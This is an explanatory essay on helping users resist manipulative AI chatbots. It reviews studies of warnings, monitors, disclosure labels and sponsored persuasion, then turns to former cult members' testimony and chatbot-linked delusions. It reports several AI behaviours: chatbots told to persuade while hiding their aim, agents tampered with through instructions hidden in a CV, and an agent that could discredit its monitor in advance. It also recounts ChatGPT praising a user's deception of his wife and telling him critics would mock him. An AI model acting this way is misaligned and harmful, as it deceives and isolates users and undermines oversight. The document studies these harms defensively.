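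Smith and colleagues also warn of a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave. Their experiment couldn't measure this effect because participants had to send at least seven messages. Joan can close the supermarket's chat whenever she likes, and she would lose little by doing so now that she has found the plan's terms.

### Warnings at the moment of need

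The monitor in *AI Watchdog* works from the text of the conversation. In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to contain a "dark pattern", a manipulative design or tactic. In two of the five groups, when the monitor's classifier detected a dark pattern, an animated dog barked, named the suspected kind and asked the user to think again.

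One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups had a briefing beforehand, a form of the inoculation described earlier, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. This is how often each group of 30 followed the recommendations that came with a dark pattern:

| Help | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|
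| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning made a statistically significant difference. The briefings may have helped too, but groups of 30 are too small to confirm a drop of about 12 points. The two warning groups didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that compulsory writing weakens a warning. But it gives designers little reason to interrupt people with writing tasks.

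The clearest example was a choice between two real hotels. The chatbot praised the hotel with the lower rating and the higher price. Of the people without help, 50 per cent chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the simple warning. Both hotels had links to their Google listings, so anyone could have compared them.

Yet most participants seemed not to notice the manipulation. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. The simple warning didn't significantly increase flagging or participants' sense afterwards that dark patterns had been present. Perhaps some saw no point in flagging a message that the barking dog had already warned them about, though that wouldn't explain their answers afterwards. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants went along with 77.0 per cent of the suggestions that came with flattery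 and flagged 4.0 per cent of those messages.

The classifier agreed with the script on about 80 per cent of replies, much better than Smith and colleagues managed from text alone. The manipulation was probably easier to recognise. The script had the chatbot compliment the user's taste, for instance, or claim to remember the smell of bread, and human coders mostly agreed on which replies did so. A seller trying to hide its aim would be a harder test. The participants also had nothing at stake, since none of them had to stay in the hotel.

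Warnings seem to work better when they interrupt people. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had tampered with, for example by hiding instructions in a CV so that a recruitment agent ranked the candidates wrongly. Among participants who saw one disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed anything odd, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25 per cent of those who got an alert that stopped them until they acknowledged it. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, and every group got some warning, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

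The alerts helped most when the problem was easy to check. For a badly written cover letter, the share of people who noticed the problem rose from 6.3 per cent with the disclaimer to 40 per cent with the alert. For a travel comparison with an inflated price, it rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent. Many people who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the problem trusted the agents more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. Joan could make the same mistake if the supermarket's chat window showed a notice about AI safety.

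### Saying what the system is for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this protects people. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot representing a campaign. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to disclose that goal.

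A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The last third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. The chatbot itself was the same for everyone. Support for the policy rose by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

| What people saw | Average change |
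|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and statement of intent | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for the policy issue, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points and could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, and 97.8 per cent remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it, since at least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Among those who saw no label, 29.5 per cent falsely remembered one.

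The statement of intent reduced the change by about 6.8 points compared with either of the other groups, with a margin of error from about 4 to 9 points. This is a fairly small effect (0.25 standard deviations), but it halved the chatbot's influence. Orchinik and Rand's few sentences about what language models can do had a similar effect. People who saw the statement also silently argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They didn't become noticeably angrier, but they favoured somewhat stronger penalties for the campaign.

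As with that warning, less influence isn't always better, because a person who learns that a chatbot has an aim may discount true facts as well as misleading ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a related concern about governments, which might want chatbots to win support for sound policies but would be at a disadvantage if they were open about it.

The statement's usefulness also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. The researchers quoted the real instructions, but a supermarket might write "This assistant helps you find the right savings plan", which is true but incomplete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Their experiment can't show which part of the statement caused the effect, and people may pay less attention after seeing many of them.

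### "Sponsored" labels in AI shopping chats

A sponsored label reveals a commercial interest without describing the instructions behind it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of ebooks to choose one they would receive. The researchers had marked a fifth of the catalogue at random as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. "Correctly identified" in this table is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias:

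| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The label and warning doubled the score for spotting the promotion, but the drop of 5.7 points in sponsored choices could easily be due to chance. Based on the published margins of error, the true change could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of one. Results were similar for all five models used as the chatbot, which came from different companies. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the search engine did, and few people noticed the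 promotion.

Participants could then keep the book or swap it for a dollar, and just over a third kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell as much among people who had seen the labels from the start, which suggests that they had not fully taken in the labels.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that statements of intent work and sponsored labels don't. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were as good as the others on average, and a reader who saw the label and still liked the look of the book wasn't making a mistake. Joan has more reason to care about a commission, because a supermarket that earns more from one plan might be selling her a worse one. The campaign's statement also revealed an order to conceal something, which would make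 most people suspicious.

### How people explain manipulation away

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, help explain why people can read a manipulative reply and see nothing wrong. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 short scenarios. In each scenario, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request and said whether either felt manipulative.

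Participants recognised some kinds of manipulation more easily than others. Of the 34, 31 recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, and 29 objected to a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 saw anything manipulative in excessive flattery, and only 19 in a needlessly long answer. These figures probably overstate what people notice in daily life, where they have no neutral reply for comparison.

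People who missed a tactic often took compliments for ordinary politeness and padding for thoroughness. Others had the answer they needed and paid no attention to how it was presented. One participant found a chatbot's praise for stopping medication "heart-warming". Another, who knew little about AI, said she would assume the chatbot was right to place her intelligence in the top one or two per cent. A few felt uneasy but decided that this was just how chatbots behave.

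In 18.4 per cent of the cases where participants recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Someone who thinks this might find a monitor's warning about flattery fussy, which could be fair in a chat about holiday plans. But someone choosing a savings plan should look harder at whatever follows a compliment on their good sense.

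### Why most warnings can be wrong

A monitor can be fairly accurate and still give mostly false warnings. Suppose 5 per cent of replies are manipulative, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of honest replies. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 are manipulative, and the monitor flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. So only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30 per cent, are right.

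In general, if p is the share of replies that are manipulative, h the share of those the monitor catches and f the share of honest replies it flags, then

P(manipulative | warning) = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f].

With the same monitor, the result depends heavily on how common manipulation is:

| Share of replies that are manipulative | Chance that a warning is right | Chance that an unflagged reply is manipulative |
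|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

If 5 per cent of replies are manipulative, and a monitor flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of honest replies, about 30 per cent of the replies it flags are manipulative. Making the monitor catch every manipulative reply raises that share only to 34 per cent. Reducing false alarms to 2 per cent of honest replies instead raises it to 68 per cent.

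The monitor in *AI Watchdog* allows a more realistic calculation. In the group with the simple warning, it missed an average of 1.27 of the ten scripted replies and raised 4.07 alarms on the other 18. About two thirds of its warnings were therefore right, which was evidently good enough to help. But more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only 5 per cent had been, the same error rates would have made about 17 per cent of the warnings right. (The script isn't a perfect standard, but human coders found a dark pattern in only 2 per cent of the replies meant to be neutral.)

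The chance of a false warning also grows over a conversation. If a monitor flags 10 per cent of honest replies and its errors are independent, an honest agent that writes ten replies has a 65 per cent chance of at least one warning. Joan should give little weight to a single flag. Four flags in ten replies would be much more worrying, unless the monitor is repeating the same mistake, as it might with an agent that is sincerely enthusiastic.

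The absence of a warning can also mislead a user. A monitor that checks only the supermarket's chat might flag "closes at midnight", but it can't detect that the agent left out a withdrawal charge unless it also has the plan's terms.

### What wrong warnings cost

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a warden, which privately warned users, with both manipulative and honest agents. Manipulative agents got their way in 65.4 per cent of conversations without the warden and 30.4 per cent with it. But the warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest agent. When an honest consultant discussed the strengths and weaknesses of two job candidates, the warden sometimes mistook this for steering. Users rated the warden's trustworthiness 3.9 out of 5, and they had no easy way to tell its good warnings from its bad ones.

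Half of the agents in that experiment were manipulative. The warden prevents bad decisions in 35.0 per cent of conversations with manipulative agents and spoils good ones in 8.6 per cent of conversations with other agents. At those rates, it would prevent and spoil equal numbers of decisions if about 20 per cent of agents in ordinary life were manipulative. If only 5 per cent were, then in 1,000 conversations it would prevent about 18 bad decisions and spoil about 82 good ones.

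This calculation treats the two mistakes as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If being manipulated is five times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the warden is worth having once about 5 per cent of agents are manipulative. Some false alarms in the experiment also did little damage. When the warden objected to a justified request for access to a folder, users typically offered to upload the specific files instead. Joan could similarly respond to a doubtful warning with a quick precaution, such as taking a screenshot or rereading one clause.

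False alarms can also damage trust in honest sources more widely. Wack and Warren cite experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact checks and media-literacy lessons reduced people's belief in true information as well as false. By contrast, Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people believed the unlabelled ones more, as though somebody had checked them. A user with a monitoring tool may likewise assume that every unflagged reply is safe.

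DISARM hints at something similar with AI systems. By the end of the experiment, after the researchers had revealed the agent's aim, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. Those who had seen the flags lost more of their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind. Some loss of trust is reasonable after meeting a manipulative agent, but the loss extended to honest assistants too.

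A wrong warning may also be deliberate. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, cites research by Hameleers and Marquart in which misinformation labels maliciously applied to authentic content made it less credible. Anyone who controls a trusted monitoring tool could discredit a competitor in the same way.

### Who runs the monitor, and what the accused could say

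People may give an AI monitor's warnings more weight than they deserve. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) tested warnings on 2,049 people, labelling them as coming from a social media platform, other users, fact-checkers or AI. All four reduced trust in false information, but the AI warnings did so modestly more, particularly among people who had little trust in news organisations. The warnings were about information, not another chatbot, and opinions of AI may have changed since. If the result still holds, a monitor's owner has a good deal of influence.

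Joan should ask who runs the monitor and what that company gains, as she did with the two systems. Her assistant's provider might offer a monitor that is strict with shops' agents but lenient with the provider's own products. The supermarket might offer one that never flags a deadline. *AI Watchdog* recommends a monitor that is separate from the chatbot's provider and independently audited, since the monitor itself can be used to steer people.

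The paper also argues for running the monitor on the user's own device. A monitor has to read every message, and it could learn which users are easiest to influence. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations and were less aware of the manipulation, so an unscrupulous seller would want to know who they are. The prototype ran on the researchers' server, although anyone can download the classifier it used.

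Outsiders who run a monitor have less to hide than the business that runs the agent, but they also have much less information. DISARM's flags were so well informed because they came from inside the agent, and only the business that runs an agent can supply such information. Regulators could require businesses to disclose their agents' instructions to an auditor, who could then check the monitor's warnings against them, but none of these experiments tried that.

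None of them let the accused system respond to its accuser either. The campaign's chatbot, for example, had no information about which label each person had seen. A real seller might well use evidential preemption against a monitor. The supermarket's agent could first tell Joan, "Your browser may flag this message. It flags every deadline, and most of its warnings are false."

That could well be true, since with the figures above, 70 per cent of the monitor's warnings would be wrong. An honest agent would be right to say so, but a manipulative agent could say the same thing to protect itself. A fair test would include both kinds of agent, with and without the chance to reply, and measure how often people still made the right decision. Nobody has run that test yet, so the benefits measured so far apply only to agents that don't dispute the warnings.

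If a monitor did flag the supermarket's deadline, Joan would do best to look at the highlighted phrase and ignore the word "manipulation", because a real deadline would also put pressure on her.

The table compares each aid with no aid, or with the weaker version named in the row. One of the aids is source links, which Kim and colleagues tested in the Theta experiment described earlier. The figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the aids.

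| Aid | Noticing | Believing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags based on the agent's own plan (Smith and colleagues) | Rated the advice as more biased: 5.6 against 4.3 out of 7 | Moved 3.3 points towards the agent's aim, against 15.3 | Less intention to follow the advice; actual choices not measured |
| Simple warning at the moment of need (*AI Watchdog*) | No clear change | Not measured | Followed 53.7% of steered recommendations, against 71.7% |
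| The same warning with a compulsory written reply (*AI Watchdog*) | No clear change | Not measured | 63.0% against 71.7%, not significant |
| Briefing beforehand (*AI Watchdog*) | No clear change | Not measured | About 60% against 71.7%, not significant |
| Private advice from a second model (Wachowiak and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Manipulative agents succeeded 30.4% of the time, against 65.4%; honest agents lost 8.6 points |
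| Interrupting alert instead of one disclaimer (*Are You Sure?*) | 25% noticed something odd, against 8.6% | Not measured | Not compared here |
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Nearly everyone already knew | Moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 | Not measured |
| Statement of intent with an AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Rated the chat as more manipulative, by 0.6 points out of 7 | Moved 6.3 points, against 12.6 | Not measured |
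| "Sponsored" label and warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Score for spotting promoted books 35.1%, against 17.9% | Not measured | 55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2%, not significant |
| Source links (Kim and colleagues; hotel choice from *AI Watchdog*) | Most people never opened one | Gave the same wrong answer as the AI 68.2% of the time, against 78.2% | Half of those without a warning chose the worse hotel despite the links |

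## Weighing the accounts of people who have left

Joan might also find a post on a savings forum by a man who used her assistant for a year and once trusted it. He writes that it manipulated him the whole time and turned him against his bank, and he tells everyone to delete it. He has much more experience with the assistant than she does, but he is angry, and she knows nothing else about him.

Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how to weigh similar accounts from former members of cults and other high-control groups. Much of the argument concerns Hare Krishna, the Children of God (later called The Family) and the Unification Church, which all recruited young people in that decade. Outsiders called Unification Church members Moonies, after the church's founder, Sun Myung Moon. Many sociologists avoid the word "cult" and call such groups new religious movements.

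### Why some researchers distrust former members

In 1979 the sociologists David Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia described former members' stories about the Unification Church as "atrocity tales". According to Kent and Swanson (2017) in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, the three sociologists argued that such stories turn the public against a group and justify action against it. One such action was deprogramming, in which relatives hired someone to argue a member out of the group, often after seizing and holding him. The sociologists considered it unimportant whether the stories were true. Their theory is about the stories' purpose, so it is not evidence that any of them is false, though later writers often treated it that way.

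The Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson wrote in *Apostates and New Religious Movements* (1994) that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat a former member as a reliable source. He argued that a former member has to explain both why he joined and why he changed his mind, and that both are embarrassing. A story that the group deceived him when he was lonely or depressed explains both without blaming him. The story also helps him return to ordinary society, and journalists reward him for the lurid parts.

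Linda Epstein's case, which Kent and Swanson describe, shows why people worried about the accounts of those who had left, since each of hers suited the people around her when she gave it. In March 1975, deprogrammers in Toronto spent three nights persuading the 19-year-old to leave Hare Krishna. She signed a prepared statement saying she would have killed her parents if the leaders had ordered it. The statement also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever went back, whatever she might say, because she would not be acting freely. This request was evidential preemption against her own future testimony. She rejoined in December and later swore that she had done so by choice and had signed the statement under duress.

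Surveys suggest that the company former members keep influences how they describe their old group. James R. Lewis's *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986) reports a survey of 154 former members of controversial groups. The more contact they had with the anti-cult movement (the campaigners, counsellors and deprogrammers who opposed such groups), the more likely they were to describe their old group in stereotyped, negative terms. Trudy Solomon found the same in 1981 among former members of the Unification Church. In *Sects & Stats* (2014), Lewis reports that he later found mostly positive attitudes among former members of two other groups.

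### What the replies establish

The psychologist Michael Langone (1993), in *Research on Destructive Cults*, objects that Lewis's correlation doesn't show that anti-cult groups caused the harsh accounts. The people a group has harmed most may be the most likely to seek out its critics. The critics may also help them recognise real exploitation, while people without such help may play down a bad experience because it is painful to admit they were deceived.

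The first of these explanations works less well for forced deprogramming, because the members didn't choose it. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, a study of 66 former members, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter also found more negative views among those who had been through deprogramming. Perhaps parents were more willing to hire a deprogrammer when their child's situation was worse, but some direct influence seems likely. That influence doesn't make the accounts false. If Joan learned about commissions from a consumer group, she might describe the supermarket's agent more harshly and more accurately.

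Researchers have obtained very different pictures depending on which former members they found:

| Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|
| 66 former members of the Unification Church | 89% got "some positive things" out of membership, and 53% thought current members should leave |
| 45 people who had left three groups without deprogramming | 67% felt "wiser for the experience", 9% felt duped or brainwashed, and 7% felt angry |
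| About 300 former members of 101 groups | 88% considered their group harmful or very harmful |

The first row comes from Galanter's study and the second from interviews by the sociologist Stuart Wright, who found people through posters, newspaper advertisements and personal referrals. The third is Langone's own survey. Langone reports in *Questionnaire study preliminary report* that only 13 per cent of respondents had been through forced deprogramming and 60 per cent had left without formal help, so forced deprogramming can't explain most of the survey's results. But most respondents seem to have sought help at some point. About two thirds also knew other former members who had not sought help, an average of 28 each, and nobody asked those roughly 5,500 people what they thought.

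In 1996, Benjamin Zablocki compared the consistency of answers from 105 former members of religious communities, 176 believers and 109 people from non-religious communes. The former members were no less consistent than the other groups. This counts against Wilson's view that former members are suggestible and keep enlarging their grievances. It doesn't show that their answers were true, since a person can tell the same false story every time.

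Current members have reasons to shape their stories too. Wilson himself wrote in 1990 that converts learn to describe their conversion as their group expects. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, a 1979 study of 50 members and former members, Ungerleider and Wellisch found no sign of mental illness in the legal sense. But they had told participants they were willing to present the findings in court, and they acknowledged that many members cooperated for this reason. Langone adds that members had elevated scores on a scale meant to detect people trying to look good.

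In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins faults both critics and defenders of the groups for deciding in advance whom to believe. Some critics accept whatever former members say and dismiss current members as deluded, while some defenders do the reverse. A user who believes every complaint about a chatbot, or every satisfied customer, makes the same mistake.

### Checking the accounts against records

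Researchers have found that former members' accounts vary in how well they match other records. Sceptics often grouped Maria Monk's 1836 exposé of a convent with the 1875 memoir of Ann-Eliza Young, a former wife of the Mormon leader Brigham Young. Monk's book was fiction presented as a memoir. But according to Kent and Swanson, modern historians have confirmed many of Ann-Eliza Young's claims, including her account of an 1856 migration in which at least 220 people died pulling handcarts to Utah.

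Kent and Swanson also examine a 1995 English custody case, in which a grandmother sought custody of a child whose mother belonged to The Family. The judge, Alan Ward, expected former members to exaggerate, partly because anti-cult groups had helped the grandmother collect evidence. He thought one of her witnesses did exaggerate. Another, known as KJ, was openly campaigning against The Family, but Ward wrote of her account that "even stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black". Her evidence was detailed, she praised a member who deserved it, and she passed up several chances to make the group look worse.

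A third witness, MB, described an exorcism in terms that Ward found hard to believe. He later read the group's own account, apparently a transcript of a recording, and concluded that she had understated what happened. By contrast, he caught several current members lying. One boy, who had himself been under a "silence restriction", kept quiet when an interviewer filming evidence for another court asked whether children had heard of such restrictions.

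The case refutes the claim that courts can never rely on former members, but it doesn't show that former members are usually more truthful than current ones. The Family taught its members that they could lie to protect the group, so its witnesses were probably less reliable than most. Kent and Swanson also chose the case themselves, and other scholars had criticised Kent for using former members' testimony. Kent and Swanson once attribute "unconvincing histrionics" to a current member, but the passage they quote describes one of the grandmother's witnesses.

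Their other case concerns the Gentle Wind Project, a group in Maine that sold "Healing Instruments". Jim Bergin and Judy Garvey left after 17 years and wrote online that the group had no proper studies to support its claims. The group's website suggested that Garvey might have a history of mental illness, and the group sued them both. That dispute ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish who was right. But in a separate case brought by the state, a consent decree found that the group's leaders had broken the law by presenting the instruments as scientifically tested and proven. The decree supported the pair's claim about the studies without anyone having to judge Garvey's character.

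### How many people resist

Some former members make the broader claim that the group's techniques were impossible to resist. In the best-known check on this claim, the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90 per cent didn't join, and most of those who did had left within two years. In *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, she says that such groups are worse at keeping members than other social groups. Richardson reports in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that more than 57,000 young people had joined The Family over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members.

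Techniques that fail with nine people in ten are not irresistible, but they may still be manipulative, just as a false deadline is still false if it persuades only one customer in ten. Barker's figures also don't show how much pressure the remaining tenth felt, or how free they were to leave once they had given up a job or lost touch with their family. The figures are a good reason to doubt a former member who says "nobody could have said no", but not one who says "they lied to me about where the money went".

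### What made people leave

Wright's interviews also covered why people left. Some had spent time outside the group's control, and others had fallen in love with another member, which gave them a competing loyalty. Some saw that the promised transformation of the world wasn't happening. Others noticed that the group, particularly its leaders, didn't live up to its ideals.

James Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, mostly in Britain, and found that they had seldom left mainly because their beliefs had changed. They were exhausted by constant fund-raising, resented how much better the leaders lived, or felt guilty and belittled. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time and then left suddenly after a chance conversation, a taste of freedom or a bout of homesickness.

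Former members gave these explanations after leaving, so they may have left things out. Wright interviewed 45 current members for comparison, but the groups gave him access to them. Still, both researchers found that ordinary events and relationships mattered more than somebody winning an argument.

One likely reason is that groups prepare their members for arguments. The Family warned children in a comic that enemies would persecute them and chase them out of the city. Hostile questions from outside could then seem to confirm the warning, as with Nguyen's cult leader. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in 1956 that conflict with outsiders helps a group mark its boundary. He thought that former members threaten this boundary, so the group has to fight them especially hard. Coser's argument was theoretical, and he didn't measure how much an attack strengthens anyone's attachment. But his theory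 fits the Gentle Wind Project's treatment of Garvey, and it suggests that a public campaign against a group may bring some of its members closer together.

### People who have left a chatbot

Some people now describe leaving a delusional relationship with a chatbot in much the same way. The Human Line Project, a support group for them and their families, had about 200 members by August 2026, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Gemini helped one of the group's founders, Allan Brooks, stop believing in ChatGPT's mathematical discovery.

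One of its moderators is James, a father from New York state who works in technology and gave reporters only his middle name. CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that he began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT in May 2025. He came to believe it was conscious and spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT praised this cover story and wrote that it "buys us time".

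After nine weeks, James read a newspaper article about Brooks, a stranger who had believed something similar and turned out to be wrong. James recognised his own experience in it, without anyone having attacked his beliefs or his chatbot. He sent the article to friends, who had known about the project but not how deeply he was involved.

James's and Brooks's stories have much in common with accounts of leaving cults. Both men felt they had an urgent mission, and James kept his secret. ChatGPT prepared Brooks for criticism by telling him that people always laugh at what threatens their comfort, expertise or status. It also told him that the authorities would soon realise he was right, and NPR reports that his certainty began to weaken when nobody replied. That failed prediction resembles the failed promises in Wright's interviews. Some attachment can remain afterwards. Brooks still said "we"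 when he described what he and the chatbot had done, and most of Galanter's former Moonies kept some loyalty to the church.

The comparison also fails in other ways. James and Brooks had no fellow believers to watch them or shun them if they left, and neither report describes a leader with a plan. OpenAI gains when people use ChatGPT, but neither report offers evidence that anyone there wanted these men to believe what they did. What happened to them may therefore be closer to extreme sycophancy than to manipulation.

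The most useful difference is that chatbot conversations are recorded in writing, while former cult members usually have to rely on memory. Gold could quote from chat logs that James shared, and CNN also reviewed Brooks's conversations, though it had not confirmed the stories of other members of the support group. A full transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and what the user had written just before, but not whether the user would have become ill anyway. Selected screenshots may leave out the messages that matter. James thinks an earlier conversation about conscious AI set off a role-play that he didn't recognise as one.

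The sceptics' questions about former cult members apply here too. People in the Human Line Project share a vocabulary, including "spiral" for what happened to them, and hear one another's stories every week. Brooks is suing OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in how people see his case. None of this makes his account false, and the transcript supports much of it, but it is a reason to read the transcript as well as the interviews.

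The group's stories also can't show how common such experiences are. Etienne Brisson, another founder, wrote to about 25 people early on and received about ten replies, six of which involved a death or a hospital stay. He had looked for people who posted about such experiences, so that proportion can't be applied to ordinary users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. The company doesn't know how many of them would have shown those signs without a chatbot. Most people who use chatbots are unharmed, as were most people who attended Barker's workshops.

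### Testing one person's account

Joan can't survey former users of her assistant, but she can ask a few things about the man on the forum:

| Question | Why it matters | The forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Did he experience it himself? | Ward worried that witnesses might present other people's stories as their own | Yes, by his account |
| Is it specific? | Detail can be checked, and KJ's detail helped to convince Ward | No, he gives no examples |
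| Does anything independent support it? | The group's own record of the exorcism supported MB | Nothing yet |
| Has the account stayed the same? | Epstein's changed when her company did | This is his only post about it |
| Who helped him to tell it, and who gains? | Epstein signed a prepared statement | Unknown, though his profile advertises a rival chatbot |

No single answer settles whether to believe a witness. Ward believed MB even though she had relatives who wanted to destroy The Family. A true account may change for good reasons, as when someone remembers more or finds an old message. A story that grows whenever its audience grows is more worrying. A witness who mentions something good about the system, or declines an easy chance to accuse it, deserves a little more trust, although a clever liar could do the same.

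Joan asks the man for an example. He posts a screenshot in which the assistant calls his bank "outdated" and recommends another, whose advert appears beside the reply. If the screenshot is genuine, Joan has a specific reason to be careful when her assistant recommends a bank. The screenshot doesn't show that the assistant manipulated him for a year, and it doesn't change what clause 4 of her savings plan says.

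### Helping someone who is still involved

A friend or relative may face a harder problem than Joan's, because the person they're worried about has already learned to distrust critics. No trial seems to have compared ways of helping such a person leave a chatbot. The advice here comes mainly from people who left cults or recovered from delusions, and the same approach may have failed with others who never told their story.

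The first step is to stay in touch and talk about other subjects too. Wright's and Beckford's interviews suggest that outside relationships and time away matter, so a weekend visit may do more good than a long message about how language models work. James says the support group gives him the disagreement and delay of ordinary conversation, which ChatGPT never did. Brooks calls human connection the cure, but he is speaking from experience. It hasn't been tested as a treatment, and it doesn't always work. Dex, another founder of the group, had hoped to reconnect with his wife, who believed she was talking to spirits through ChatGPT, but he has given up that hope and they are divorcing.

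When the subject comes up, asking about a particular promise is probably better than attacking the chatbot. A question like "Who did it say would reply, and by when?" gives the person something to check, while the chatbot may have already warned them that a jealous friend would say "It's brainwashing you." If the person seems willing, the friend could also offer an account by someone who believed something similar, since that is what got through to James.

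Force is hard to justify, even though it sometimes seems to work. In Langone's 1984 survey of parents, 63 per cent of deprogrammings ended with the member leaving the group, and in the rest the member went back. But Beckford found that about three quarters of British recruits left the Unification Church within a year of joining. Someone who leaves after deprogramming might therefore have left without it, though the figures don't show that deprogramming did worse than waiting, because the two groups may have differed in many ways. Seizing someone can also do serious harm.

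If the person has stopped sleeping or eating, talks about suicide or might hurt somebody, the friend should contact a doctor or the emergency services immediately and leave any discussion of what the chatbot is until later. Brooks reports all of these signs except the risk of hurting somebody, and Gold quotes Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who had admitted 12 patients with psychosis that talking to chatbots had partly made worse.

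Someone who leaves may still speak fondly of the chatbot. Dex says this can be very upsetting for relatives, but he has also learned from it that people in a spiral feel important and closely listened to. A friend who knows that can ask what the person misses and perhaps provide some of it.

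## Correcting a false belief and acting when the dispute stays open

Someone who stops trusting an AI system may still believe things it told her. Joan no longer relies on the supermarket's agent for information about charges. But it has also told her that most customers leave their money in for three years, and that her assistant is protecting its provider's business. She never really decided to believe either statement, and both could still affect what she does about the plan.

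### What a correction leaves behind

Psychologists call this continued influence, the effect a false claim keeps on reasoning after the person has accepted its correction. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, had 81 students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. In most versions, an early message blamed careless storage of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. One group later read that the closet had been empty. Another read the same correction and then a report of petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The students then answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. This is how many inferences they drew, on average, that fitted the paint and gas story:

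| What the students read | Inferences based on paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Signs of arson, with no mention of paint or gas | 2.10 |

The bare correction made almost no difference to how much people relied on the false story, although 95 per cent of that group remembered the correction. The group that read about arson relied on the false story much less, even though only 75 per cent of them remembered the correction.

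Johnson and Seifert argue that readers need a cause to connect the explosions, the fumes and the heat, so if a correction removes the only cause they have, they go back to it. In another of their experiments, the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, where they couldn't have started the fire. Most students remembered them but seldom used them to explain anything.

Correcting a false message quickly doesn't seem to stop people from relying on it. In an earlier version of the experiment, Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, corrected the message immediately for some students and much later for others. Both groups relied on the false message about equally.

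These were small experiments with students and an invented fire, and later research suggests that the leftover effect is usually smaller. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The average remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. A false belief from an assistant that someone has trusted for a year could easily meet all three conditions.

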